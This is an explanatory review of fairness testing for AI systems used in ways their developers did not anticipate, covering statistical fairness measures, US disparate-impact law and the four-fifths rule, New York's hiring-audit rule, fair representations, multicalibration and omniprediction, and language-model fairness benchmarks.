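# Fairness testing of AI systems across downstream uses the developer did not anticipate

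## What a fairness test measures, and why the use matters

Fairness testing of AI systems checks whether a system treats some groups of people worse than others. Researchers, companies and regulators test systems that screen job applicants, score borrowers, recognise faces or write text. These tests have found serious failures. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues, 2024) cites software that wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants than for white ones, and face recognition that failed much more often on dark skin. However, a pass applies only to the use that was tested, and people may later use the system for something else.

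Before running a fairness test, the tester has to choose a task, a population, an outcome and a measure. The task is what the system does, such as ranking CVs. The population is the people it is used on. The outcome is the fact about those people that the system ought to track, such as whether they do the job well. The measure is the number used to compare groups. An employer might test a CV-ranking tool on last year's applicants for warehouse jobs, take a supervisor's rating after six months as the outcome, and compare the shares of men and women who get an interview. If a hospital then buys the tool to rank applicants for nursing posts, the population and the outcome both change. If a university uses it to pick students for scholarships, the task changes as well, and perhaps the measure. The old result may still hold, but someone would have to test the tool again in its new use to find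 out.

### Measures of fairness

Protected attributes define the groups in a test. These are characteristics, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination. The simplest measure is based on the selection rate, the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) defines it as SR_i = P(f(X) = 1 | A = i), the probability that the system's decision f(X) is favourable for a member of group i. Demographic parity holds when this rate is the same for every group.

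Equalized odds brings in the outcome. Under the definition in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), the prediction Ŷ and the protected attribute A must be independent, conditional on the true outcome Y. For yes-or-no decisions and two groups that comes to:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1.

With y = 1, the equation compares how often the system picks people who would do the job well (the true-positive rate) across groups. With y = 0, it compares how often the system picks people who would do the job badly (the false-positive rate). A perfect predictor always meets this standard, but it breaks demographic parity if good candidates are more common in one group than in another.

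Calibration applies to scores rather than decisions. A score is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the people assigned a probability of 70% have the outcome. As a fairness measure, calibration has to hold within each group. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) describes a related but weaker condition, predictive value parity, which requires only that the system's positive decisions be correct equally often in every group, and that the same be true of its negative decisions.

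Some of these measures need data that are harder to get. Selection rates can be calculated from the decisions alone. Equalized odds and calibration need the true outcome, and an employer rarely finds out how the people it turned away would have done. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) accepts this as a reason for New York City's hiring software law to use selection rates, but calls the measure limited and misleading for judging whether a system is fair. Two groups can pass at equal rates while the system misjudges the individuals in one of them.

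### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

US discrimination law uses two concepts that correspond only loosely to statistical measures of fairness. Disparate treatment means deciding on the basis of a protected characteristic. Zollo and colleagues explain that, for software, people often take this to mean that the characteristic must not be an input. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. An employer whose model picks men at a higher rate than women could face a disparate-impact claim even if the model never processes anyone's sex.

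Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination, divides a disparate-impact claim into three steps. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel sets them out in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). First, the worker shows that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

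The four-fifths rule is a rough guide to whether a disparity is worth examining. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. In the EEOC's text (2024), a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, another name for disparate impact, and a higher rate generally does not. However, a smaller gap can count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on few people. The use also matters under the guidelines, because evidence that justifies a procedure for pass/fail screening may not be enough to justify it for ranking.

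The legal standing of the guidelines is now uncertain. In its June 2026 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel called them unconstitutional, saying they press employers into race-based decisions. The opinion does not have the force of law, as the law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), and workers can still bring disparate-impact claims. The EEOC has also moved to withdraw the guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the regulatory agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Outside the guidelines, New York City requires auditors to compute the ratio, and researchers commonly treat 0.8 as the line between fair and unfair selection rates.

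### One score, two cutoffs

Suppose a model gives a score between 0 and 1 to 100 people in each of two groups, A and B. One employer interviews everyone who scores at least 0.5. Another has fewer places and interviews only those who score at least 0.8.

| Cutoff | Group A passes | Group B passes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 of 100 | 57 of 100 | 0.95 |
| 0.8 | 20 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.50 |

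The first employer meets the four-fifths rule with room to spare and the second fails it badly. Nobody retrained the model or altered a single score. Group B simply has fewer people near the top, and that only matters to an employer who selects from the top. A developer who tested at 0.5 would have reported a near-equal result, and truthfully. (With groups this small, the gap between 20 and 10 is itself on the edge of statistical significance: a simple test for two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.05. With 1,000 people in each group and the same rates there would be no doubt.)

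The choice of outcome can matter as much as the cutoff. Suppose 50 people in group A and 25 in group B would do well in the second employer's job, including everyone who scores at least 0.8. The employer picks 20 of the 50 good candidates in group A and 10 of the 25 in group B, which is 40% of each, and no bad candidates. Equalized odds holds exactly, although group B's selection rate is half of group A's. Now suppose the employer uses the same scores for another job, which 50 people in each group would do well, again including all the high scorers. It picks the same 30 people, but the true-positive rates are now 40% and 20%, so equalized odds fails. Calibration depends on the scores and the outcome, not the cutoff, so a calibration test could not detect the drop from 0.95 to 0.50.

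The cutoff problem also arises with real scores. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias every year, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets the method. For a tool that scores candidates, the auditor finds the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample, then divides it by the share for the highest-scoring group. The audit therefore uses the median as its cutoff, even if the employer uses a different one.

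Filippi and colleagues at the company Holistic AI checked how much it matters whether a test splits scores at the median or at the real cutoff. They used data on 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company that had trained ten models and split candidates at a score of 50 out of 100. Testing each model for gender and ethnicity gave 20 comparisons. In 16 of them, the median and the real cutoff gave the same result under the four-fifths rule, which requires a ratio of at least 0.8. In 3 of the 4 that disagreed, the median test missed a shortfall that appeared at the real cutoff. For one model, candidates of two or more ethnicities had a ratio of 0.85 at the median but 0.75 at the score of 50.

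One of the four disagreements is nearly a tie (0.800 against 0.786, for Black candidates), so the count slightly overstates the problem. But the company's cutoff was in the middle of the scale, where the researchers had expected little difference from the median. Selecting only the top tenth of applicants is much further from what the audit examined.

An invented case from the same paper shows how large the gap can be. Two groups have bell-shaped score distributions with the same average, 50, but one group's scores are bunched together (a standard deviation of 6) and the other's are spread out (14). Half of each group scores above 50, so the median test gives a perfect ratio of 1. At a cutoff of 60, about 5% of the bunched group and 24% of the spread-out group pass. At a cutoff of 40, the figures are 95% and 76%, so the employer's choice of cutoff determines which group is disadvantaged.

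New York's rule also allows the population and the task to differ between audit and use. An employer that has never used a tool may rely on an audit of other employers' applicants, who may be very different from its own. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rule does not settle whether the auditor should test the tool alone or the whole decision process around it. When a group is small, one person's result can also change the ratio substantially. In the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's own worked example, 7 of 17 Native American women pass, giving a ratio of 0.789. If one more had passed, the ratio would have been 0.90.

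### Developers, deployers and four kinds of use

So far one employer could have run the test and chosen the cutoff, but these jobs often fall to different organisations. The developer builds a model and makes it available to others, and the deployer uses it in a product or decision process. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Klarna, whose AI assistant runs on OpenAI's models. The paper follows EU law in using "provider" for the developer, and also applies the term to companies that only host other people's models. Under the EU's AI Act, a deployer that modifies a model heavily enough may also become a provider.

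The split matters most for general-purpose models, which developers offer for many tasks rather than one named use. As Raman and colleagues describe, fairness researchers broadly agree that what counts as fair depends on the context, yet a general-purpose model is used in many contexts that its developer may not have foreseen.

Suppose a developer sells a language model mainly for drafting and summarising text. Summarising customer complaints is an intended use, and the developer may well have tested it. Ranking job applicants is foreseeable, since anyone could guess that employers will try it, but the developer may never have tested it. The developer forbids other uses, which might include lending decisions without human review. Finally, there are uses nobody thought of. Examples are hard to give in advance, but one might be a landlord pasting in tenants' emails and asking which tenants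 will pay late.

Any use other than the intended ones can be unanticipated, meaning that the developer did not plan or test for it, but the remedy depends on the kind of use. A developer could write a test for CV ranking today. A developer who bans a use has foreseen it, but the ban produces no test result, so a deployer who ignores the ban has no fairness results to consult. No one can write a specific test for a use that nobody has imagined, so only a method that covers many uses at once could help. The distinction also matters in law, because some legal duties depend on what a developer could reasonably have foreseen.

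### Three ways to miss discrimination

A competent test can miss discrimination because it uses the wrong outcome. Testers often have to use a proxy, a measurable outcome that stands in for the one that matters, such as medical cost for medical need. Supervisors' ratings are a proxy for good work. If supervisors unfairly rate one group lower, a model that predicts the ratings equally well for everyone will pass a test against those ratings because it has learned the supervisors' bias. That model might be harmless when used to forecast next year's ratings but do a good deal of harm when used to choose whom to promote.

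A fairness test may also examine the wrong task. This is a particular risk with models that generate text, because disparate-impact law deals with decisions, and a summary of a CV is not yet a decision. A developer can check that summaries are equally good for applicants of every race, but Zollo and colleagues warn that this check can miss differences that matter once an employer uses the summaries to decide whom to interview.

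Finally, a test may measure the right task and outcome under the wrong conditions. The cutoff may differ in use, or the people may differ from those in the test data. The latter is one form of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was tested on and the data it meets in use. With generative models, more conditions can differ. Testers typically ask a single question under fixed settings, while users hold long conversations and deployers change the settings or train the model further. Zollo and colleagues connect this freedom in choosing test conditions with "d-hacking", the deployment of systems that look fair on superficial tests but discriminate in practice. This can happen unintentionally, since a developer who tries several reasonable set-ups and reports the one with the smallest gap may honestly believe that the system is fair.

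## Mathematical results on fairness for tasks not yet known

A developer cannot test a system in a use that nobody has thought of, but it may still be possible to prove something about its fairness in that use. Researchers have tried two approaches. One processes the data so that later users cannot tell which group a person belongs to. The other makes predictions accurate within every group and lets later users add their own fairness requirements.

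### Fair representations

A representation is a processed version of the data that the owner passes on to later users. Mathematically, it is a function F that turns a person's record x into F(x), and later users see only F(x). F(x) may be a long list of numbers computed from a CV, or just the name of a cell into which the owner has sorted the applicant. Language models produce representations too. Luo, Wang and colleagues note in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) that many text classifiers are built on models such as BERT and GPT-4.

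*Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) describes a company that wants to share its user data with many internal teams. Auditing every team's model would be expensive, so one team processes the data once to remove signs of group membership, and the others build whatever they like with it. The hope, which goes back to a 2013 paper by Richard Zemel and colleagues, is that any classifier that runs on the processed data will be fair.

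For demographic parity, there is a simple reason why this can work. A yes-or-no classifier accepts some values of F(x) and rejects the rest, so its selection rate in a group is the share of the group with accepted values. If both groups have the same distribution over those values, every classifier selects them at the same rate, even one built by someone who wants to discriminate. If the distributions P and Q differ, the gap in selection rates can be no larger than their total variation distance:

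d(P, Q) = ½ Σ_z |P(z) − Q(z)|.

The outcome appears nowhere in this calculation, so the owner does not need to know the task.

### When the population changes

The owner does need to know the population, however. Suppose a representation sorts applicants into two cells. In task 1, half of each group falls in cell 1. Task 2 attracts different applicants, and now 50% of group A but only 20% of group B falls in cell 1. Only four classifiers are possible:

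| Who is accepted | Task 1: A and B | Task 2: A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 50% and 50% | 50% and 20% |
| Cell 2 | 50% and 50% | 50% and 80% |
| Everyone | 100% and 100% | 100% and 100% |
| No one | 0% and 0% | 0% and 0% |

All four classifiers satisfy demographic parity in task 1. In task 2, only the constant classifiers do, and they are useless because they give everyone the same prediction.

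Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) turned this into a general theorem in *Impossibility results for fair representations*. They state in the introduction that if two tasks have different distributions of unlabelled data (people's records without the outcomes), no representation can guarantee demographic parity for every non-constant classifier in both. They prove a slightly narrower result, that for every non-constant classifier there is some population in which the groups' selection rates differ by more than 0.9.

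The proof uses the fact that a classifier that is not constant must accept some people in one group and reject some people in the other. In a population made up of only those people, half from each group, the classifier accepts everyone in one group and no one in the other.

An employer is unlikely to meet such an extreme population, and some changes in population do no harm. If 30% of each group fell in cell 1 in task 2, the distribution would change but parity would still hold, so the broader wording is not strictly correct. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every population, but it does not imply that any particular change will cause discrimination.

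Still, ordinary changes can void the guarantee. Lechner and colleagues imagine a representation designed on data from 10,000 people in one group and 20,000 in another, which a bank branch then uses for 80 applicants from the first group and 37 from the second. The problem is that these applicants may not resemble the people in the original data. Lechner and colleagues stress the change in the ratio of the groups, but this alone would not matter, because a selection rate is calculated within a group.

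Equalized odds is harder to guarantee, even if the population stays the same. Suppose an employer has the same applicants for two jobs, and the representation allows perfect predictions of who would do well in each. A later user could take the perfect classifier for job 1 and use it to fill job 2. Equalized odds would then require the classifier's error rates for job 2 to be equal across groups, and the perfect classifier for job 2 would have to meet the same condition when used for job 1. Lechner and colleagues show that, except in the trivial case where one outcome is the exact opposite of the other, both conditions can hold only if the groups succeed at equal rates in each job. So if the groups succeed at different rates in even one of the jobs, no representation can allow perfect accuracy in both and also guarantee equalized odds for every classifier.

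### Approximate guarantees and their price

*Fair Representation* (Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli, 2021) examines what is possible when neither accuracy nor fairness has to be perfect. It assumes that the population does not change and measures a representation by two numbers. The first, α, is the total variation distance between the two groups, so α = 0 means that nobody can tell the groups apart. The second, β, is one minus the total variation distance between people with the outcome and people without it, so β = 0 means that a later user can predict the outcome perfectly.

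A low α does not guarantee equalized odds. Suppose half the candidates in each group would do well in a job, and F(x) is 1 for the good candidates in group A and the bad candidates in group B, and 0 for everyone else. Half of each group has the value 1, so α = 0. But an employer who accepts everyone with the value 1 accepts all the good candidates in group A and none of those in group B. This can happen because F(x) contains no information about the outcome across the whole population (β = 1).

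Shen and colleagues proved that unfairness is small when α and β are both small. For seven measures, including demographic parity, equalized odds and some forms of calibration, the unfairness is at most C · max(α, β), where the constant C depends on the measure, the sizes of the groups and how common the outcome is in each. The owner does not need to know the task when designing the representation, but the guarantee covers only tasks that the representation predicts well. Shen and colleagues consider this a minor restriction because people are unlikely to deploy a predictor that does not work. That holds only if people check whether the predictor works, which is hard when they never see the outcomes of those they turned away.

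There is also a price in accuracy. If the outcome is more common in one group than in the other, a representation cannot have both α = 0 and β = 0. In simplified form, the trade-off is

β ≥ r(1 − r) · |a − b| · (|a − b| − α) / (p(1 − p)),

where a and b are the shares of the two groups that have the outcome, r is one group's share of the population, and p is the share of the whole population with the outcome. When a = b, the right-hand side is zero or less and there is no forced trade-off.

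Shen and colleagues measured how much accuracy their fairness method lost on US census data, with sex as the protected attribute. They built a representation without using income, then trained a classifier on it to predict who earned at least $50,000. Without a fairness step, the selection rates of men and women differed by 0.177, and balanced accuracy was 0.811. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on people with the outcome and on people without it, so guessing gives 0.5.) With their method, the gap fell to 0.029 but balanced accuracy fell to 0.681, so the classifier lost about two-fifths of its advantage over guessing. The method guaranteed a gap in selection rates of at most 0.146, which is informative. For true-positive rates, it guaranteed only a gap of at most 1, the largest possible, although the observed gap was 0.038.

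The method did not reduce accuracy on artificial images in which an object's colour stood in for the protected attribute and was unrelated to its shape and size. So accuracy is lost largely because the group and the outcome are linked, as they usually are in hiring, lending and medicine.

The owner also has to estimate α from limited data. Luo and colleagues therefore test the representation before releasing it. They train an adversary, a model that predicts each person's group from the representation, and measure the selection-rate gap it produces on held-out data. If they cannot be confident that the gap is below a limit chosen by the user, they release nothing. They trained each method 20 times on each of three datasets, and theirs stayed within the limit at least 90% of the time, as intended. Several earlier methods met the limit on validation data but then often broke it on test data.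 The guarantee assumes that their adversary is the best possible, but a stronger one might exist and find a larger gap. The guarantee still holds if later users predict a new outcome, but not if the groups or their characteristics change.

Without such a guarantee, a representation can widen selection-rate gaps. Pouget and colleagues took five methods that learn a representation for one task and tested each on four other tasks in each of two datasets. The methods did reasonably well on closely related tasks. On weakly related tasks in the health data, however, classifiers trained on some of the "fair" representations had larger selection-rate gaps than classifiers trained on the raw data with no fairness step. This can happen even when the maximum gap is guaranteed. If the maximum is 0.3, a task with a gap of 0.1 on the raw data could have a gap of 0.2 on the representation. Training one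 of the methods to preserve the data in general, rather than to predict one outcome, improved results on the weakly related tasks but worsened them on the closely related ones.

### Multicalibration

The alternative is to keep the information and ensure it is accurate for everyone. A predictor is multicalibrated if it is calibrated within every group in a large collection of possibly overlapping groups. Informally, a score should mean the same thing whichever groups a person belongs to (Dwork, Lin and colleagues, 2023, *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back*).

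The formal definition in *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) allows for a small error α (not the α of the previous section). Let f(x) be the predicted probability, y the outcome (0 or 1), and c(x) = 1 if the person belongs to group c. The predictor is α-approximately multicalibrated if, for every group c in the collection,

Σ_v Pr[f(x) = v, c(x) = 1] · |v − E[y | f(x) = v, c(x) = 1]| ≤ α.

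The sum runs over all the scores v the predictor gives. Suppose women make up 40% of the population, a quarter of them get a score of 0.7, and only 60% of those women have the outcome. The score is off by 0.1 for a tenth of the population, which adds 0.01 to the sum for women. Because errors are weighted by group size, the definition gives small groups little protection. With α = 0.01, the scores of a group that makes up 1% of the population could be completely wrong.

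A weaker condition, multiaccuracy, requires only that the average prediction in each group be right. If everyone has a 50% chance of repaying a loan, a predictor that gives half of each group a score of 0 and the other half a score of 1 satisfies multiaccuracy, even though every score is wrong.

### One predictor for many objectives

Multicalibration proved useful for a problem that initially had nothing to do with fairness. In *Omnipredictors*, Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021) addressed the use of one prediction for many decisions. For example, the probability that someone has an infectious disease matters both for whether they should go for a stroll and for whether they should work in a nursing home, but a mistake does far more harm in the nursing home. Developers normally train a model for one loss function, which specifies how bad each error is. An omnipredictor is a single predictor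 that later users can adapt to any loss function in a large family without retraining it.

To adapt it, a user treats the prediction as the true probability and takes the cheapest action. If missing a case costs four times as much as a false alarm, the user should act whenever the probability is above 0.2. If a false alarm costs four times as much, the cutoff is 0.8. Write k_ℓ for this adjustment under loss ℓ. Then f is an omnipredictor for a family of losses L and a class of decision rules H if, for every ℓ in L,

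E[ℓ(y, k_ℓ(f(x)))] ≤ min_{h in H} E[ℓ(y, h(x))] + ε.

The adapted predictor does almost as well as the best rule in H, even if someone chose that rule specifically for that loss.

Gopalan and colleagues proved that multicalibration is enough for this, provided that the predictor is multicalibrated for the rules in H as well as for demographic groups. Roughly, a rule could beat the predictor only by picking out, among people with the same score, those more likely to have the outcome, and multicalibration means that no rule in H can do that. The result holds for convex losses, which grow at a steady or increasing rate as the action moves away from the best one, as long as the loss does not change too abruptly. It can fail for other losses.

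### Adding fairness constraints later

Low cost is not the same as fairness, and a user who sets cutoffs by cost alone may still select one group far more often than another. Globus-Harris and colleagues therefore extended the idea to fairness constraints chosen after training. Their main example is a limit on differences in false-positive rates, and the method works as follows:

1. The developer trains a predictor f on labelled data and makes it multicalibrated for the relevant groups, for the rules in H and for combinations of the two. If groups overlap, there is an extra condition that concerns the cutoffs in step 4.
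2. A later user chooses how far each group's false-positive rate may be from the overall rate. The method allows more slack for small groups.
3. The user collects records from the population, without outcomes. To estimate false positives, the user counts each accepted person as 1 − f(x) of a false positive, so someone accepted with a score of 0.7 counts as 0.3.
4. The user gives each group g a parameter λ_g, which starts at 0, and accepts people whose score is at least (1 + s)/(2 + s), where s = Σ_g λ_g(g(x) − β_g). Here g(x) is 1 for members of the group and 0 for others, and β_g is the group's share of the people without the outcome. At the start, s = 0 and everyone faces a cutoff of 0.5.
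5. If a group's estimated false-positive rate is too high, the user raises λ_g, which raises the cutoff for its members. If the rate is too low, the user lowers λ_g.
6. After many rounds of this, the user keeps the rules from all the rounds and applies one of them at random.

For example, suppose there is one group with β_g = 0.4, and λ_g has risen to 1. The cutoff is then about 0.62 for members and about 0.38 for everyone else. A user who wants a different constraint repeats steps 2 to 6 with the same predictor. One parameter per group is enough even if the groups overlap. With ten overlapping groups, a simpler method would need a separate cutoff for each combination of memberships, up to 1,024 in total.

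Multicalibration matters most in step 3, because the user relies on predictions in place of outcomes. *Fairness under Prediction Error in Predict-then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026) shows with simulated data that a constraint that equalises benefits according to the predictions does not equalise them according to the true outcomes, and that the true gap grows with the prediction error before levelling off. A multicalibrated predictor can also be wrong about individuals, but its errors nearly cancel out among people with the same score in the same group.

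Globus-Harris and colleagues prove that the final classifier's error rate is at most 5α + 4√α above that of the best rule in H that meets the constraint. This bound is useful only when α is very small. It is about 4 percentage points at α = 0.0001 and 45 points at α = 0.01. In practice the method may do much better than the bound. They tested it on Pennsylvania census data, with groups defined by sex and race and a standard model that they had not multicalibrated. With the limit set at 0.01, the largest violation was 0.0098 and the error rate was about 20%. This was a single preliminary test on one population.

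The method also faces a legal obstacle because it sets different cutoffs for different groups. Globus-Harris and colleagues point out that US consumer lenders cannot legally consider race directly when deciding on a loan. An employer who used the method could face a disparate-treatment claim.

Hu, Livni-Navon and colleagues (2022), in *Omnipredictors for Constrained Optimization*, cover a wider range of objectives and constraints, including demographic parity, equalized odds and limited budgets. They explain that constraints make the problem harder because a user can no longer decide about one person from that person's score alone. If there are only 1,000 doses of a vaccine, for example, whether one person should get a dose depends on everyone else's scores. They therefore treat the predictions as true probabilities and solve the problem for the whole population at once. The developer does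 not need to know the objective or the constraints in advance, but does need to know the groups. The method also requires groups that do not overlap, so a developer with overlapping groups has to split them into every possible combination, and the data and computation needed grow exponentially.

Hu and colleagues also warn that a user can satisfy a group constraint in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, a lender could give a minority group its full share of loans but choose its applicants who are most likely to default. Hu and colleagues show that an objective that rewards lending to people who will repay can prevent this.

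### Good for every objective, but not accurate for every group

Multicalibration leads to omniprediction, but Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues showed in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (October 2026) that a predictor that serves every later objective need not be fair to every group. An omnipredictor can even get the overall average wrong.

Their construction starts, roughly, with a population in which half the people have the outcome, in a pattern too complicated for any rule in H to detect. A predictor that gives everyone 0.5 is then an omnipredictor, because no rule in H does noticeably better. Raising the prediction to 1 for everyone who has the outcome, and leaving the rest at 0.5, only moves predictions towards the truth, so the new predictor is still an omnipredictor. But its average prediction is 0.75, while the true rate is 0.5.

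Showing that a model does well on many later objectives therefore does not show that its scores are accurate for any group. Casacuberta and colleagues also studied a stronger property, loss outcome indistinguishability, which requires the predictor's advantage over each rule in H to be about the same whether it is calculated from real outcomes or from outcomes simulated from the predictions. Under a mild condition on the losses, this property is equivalent to a form of multiaccuracy combined with calibration, so a predictor that has it also satisfies a kind of group fairness.

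The fairness properties also take more data to obtain. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) proves that reaching omniprediction through multicalibration takes more data than omniprediction itself. The properties can also be hard to check, because estimating a predictor's multicalibration error can be NP-hard, according to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026). This means that no efficient general method exists unless P = NP. The difficulty arises when there are too many groups for an auditor to check one by one. With a short list of groups and enough data, an auditor can calculate the error for each.

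### Which later uses the guarantees cover

The guarantees for multicalibrated predictors apply only if the outcome stays the same. A predictor of medical cost can be perfectly multicalibrated and still understate the needs of a group that receives less care for the same illness. If a hospital uses it to decide who needs treatment, the guarantee no longer applies, because need is a different outcome from cost. Fair representations avoid this problem, since their limit on selection-rate gaps holds whatever outcome the later user predicts. But the limit covers only selection rates, so a user who cares about equalized odds gets a much weaker guarantee.

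Both approaches assume that the population stays the same, so either guarantee may fail for a new hospital's patients. Multicalibration is a partial exception. Globus-Harris and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Michael Kim and colleagues that covers changes in the makeup of the population, provided that people with the same characteristics still have the same chance of the outcome. A predictor can adapt to such a change if the developer multicalibrated it for functions that describe the change, so the developer needs some idea of what the new population will look like.

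The developer must also name the groups in advance. If the developer does not list people with a particular disability, their scores may be wrong, and a later user has no guarantee that a constraint added to protect them will work.

Whether the multicalibration results cover a later use depends on what changes in that use, not on whether the developer foresaw it. They cover an employer who moves the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.8, has fewer places to fill or prefers another measure of fairness, even if the developer never imagined that employer's objective. They do not cover a hospital that uses a warehouse hiring tool to choose nurses, because both the applicants and the meaning of good work have changed, although any developer could have foreseen this use. They also do not cover the landlord with his tenants' emails, unless the developer happened to train a predictor of late payment on similar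 tenants. When a general-purpose model drafts a letter or summarises a CV, there is often no single outcome y for its output to predict, so the definition of multicalibration does not apply to the text.

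## Why the same behaviour can be fair in one use and unfair in another

A user who can choose any fairness measure still has to know which one suits the decision. Suppose a classifier wrongly rejects 20% of suitable people in each of two groups, but wrongly selects 10% of unsuitable people in group A and 30% in group B. If it screens CVs, a wrongful selection leads to an extra interview for the employer, while a wrongful rejection ends an applicant's chances. Wrongful rejections are equally common in both groups, so applicants have little reason to complain. Now suppose a tool with the same error rates recommends which defendants to jail before trial. Harmless defendants in group B are three times as likely to be recommended for jail as those in group A.

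Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) used a similar contrast between hiring and criminal justice in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. They described a "portability trap", in which designers reuse a fairness solution in a social setting it was not built for. Programmers learn to value reusable code, and code that predicts loan default looks much like code that predicts reoffending. Methods for adapting a model to a new setting treat the change purely as a change in the data. Selbst and colleagues argued that this leaves out much of what matters, and that even two courts may have different fairness concerns.

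They also make the stronger claim that fairness is a property of systems such as employment and criminal justice, and that calling a tool fair on its own is a category error. Fairness testing depends only on the narrower point that a tester who doesn't know how a tool will be used can measure its error rates but cannot tell which gap in them matters.

### Racist language in property deeds

Developers usually try to stop a model from producing racist language, but some users need a model to recognise and quote it. Raman and colleagues give the example of racial covenants, clauses in old US property deeds that barred people of certain races from buying or occupying a home. They suggest that a model "de-biased" to avoid racist language may be unusable for finding these clauses.

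A 2021 California law requires counties to find and redact racial covenants. Surani, Suzgun and colleagues built a tool to do this for Santa Clara County, which has more than 24 million deed documents (*AI for Scaling Legal Reform*, 2025). The tool needed the exact wording of each covenant, so a model that refused to repeat racist text would have been little help.

However, the results do not show that debiasing caused any failures, because Surani and colleagues did not compare one model before and after debiasing. On a test set of 739 pages, GPT-3.5 Turbo missed 22.9% of the pages with covenants when given only an instruction. The team thinks this is probably because its training data contained little similar text. With two examples in the prompt, it missed only 3.9% but wrongly flagged 23.9% of the pages without covenants. A smaller model that the team trained on labelled deeds missed 0.6%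 and wrongly flagged none.

The specially trained model made the opposite mistake when the team ran it on the county's records. It flagged some clauses from the 1970s that banned racial discrimination, because its training data contained nothing like them. The team removed most of these errors by ignoring results with a confidence below 75%.

### When to treat groups differently

Many fairness tests assume that a fair model ignores group membership. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) for language models and found that 32 made this assumption. But sometimes the right answer depends on the group. The US military draft has applied only to men. A synagogue may restrict its search for an executive director to Jewish candidates. A shop that bans headwear can refuse to let an applicant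 wear a baseball cap, but may have to allow a hijab.

Wang and colleagues built eight benchmarks of 2,000 questions each. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half of the questions and treats them the same in the other half. Four benchmarks cover facts, such as what discrimination law permits, and four cover value judgements, such as who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party.

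Each model gets two scores. Difference awareness is the share of the first 1,000 questions that it answers correctly. Context awareness is A/(A + W), where A is the number of those correct answers and W is the number of times the model picks a group when it should treat both the same. Random guessing scores about a third on each. A model that always picks a group, and picks the right one whenever there is one, scores 1 on difference awareness but 1,000/2,000, or 0.5, on context awareness.

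In late 2024, the team tested ten models. The two that did best on established benchmarks, GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b, scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on those but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. One established benchmark, BBQ, tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when answering questions. Telling models to be unbiased lowered their difference awareness in nearly every case. With that instruction, some models that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation said instead that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged distinctions raised difference awareness but lowered context awareness.

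Some people will disagree with the answers a benchmark counts as correct. One benchmark gives a model credit for supporting extra efforts to recruit Black Americans into occupations where they are underrepresented, and an opponent of affirmative action would mark those answers wrong. Wang and colleagues therefore advise users to choose the benchmarks that fit their purpose and not to average across them. Scores also depend on the format of the questions. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (Tang, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the layout of the answer options, or asking for the explanation before the answer, could move a model from one end of a ranking to the other.

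A low score may also reflect a tendency to treat everyone the same rather than an inability to recognise relevant differences. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to decide whether the situation called for distinguishing between groups before answering. On the four value-judgement benchmarks, this two-step method produced higher difference awareness than any of four other prompting methods in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark. But giving a model the correct answer to the first step did not always improve its final answer, so this tendency cannot explain every error.

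### Predicting a decision and advising on one

The right treatment can even change between two questions about the same people. Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* with 697 scenarios in six areas, including hiring, housing and criminal justice. Each scenario has two candidates with identical qualifications, one from a historically privileged group and one from a marginalised group. They asked each model to predict the likely outcome and, separately, to decide what the outcome should be. A sociologist studying discrimination needs an honest prediction, which may be that employers will favour the white candidate. An employer who used that prediction to choose whom to interview would be discriminating.

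The benchmark's main score is the share of scenarios in which the model treats the candidates equally when deciding, minus the share in which it does so when predicting. A model that always treats them equally scores 0, as does one that never does. Averaged across the six areas, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.55 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.52, while GPT-5.5 scored −0.14. All six models in the study were between 91% and 95% accurate on BBQ, so models with similar results on an established benchmark can differ greatly in this behaviour.

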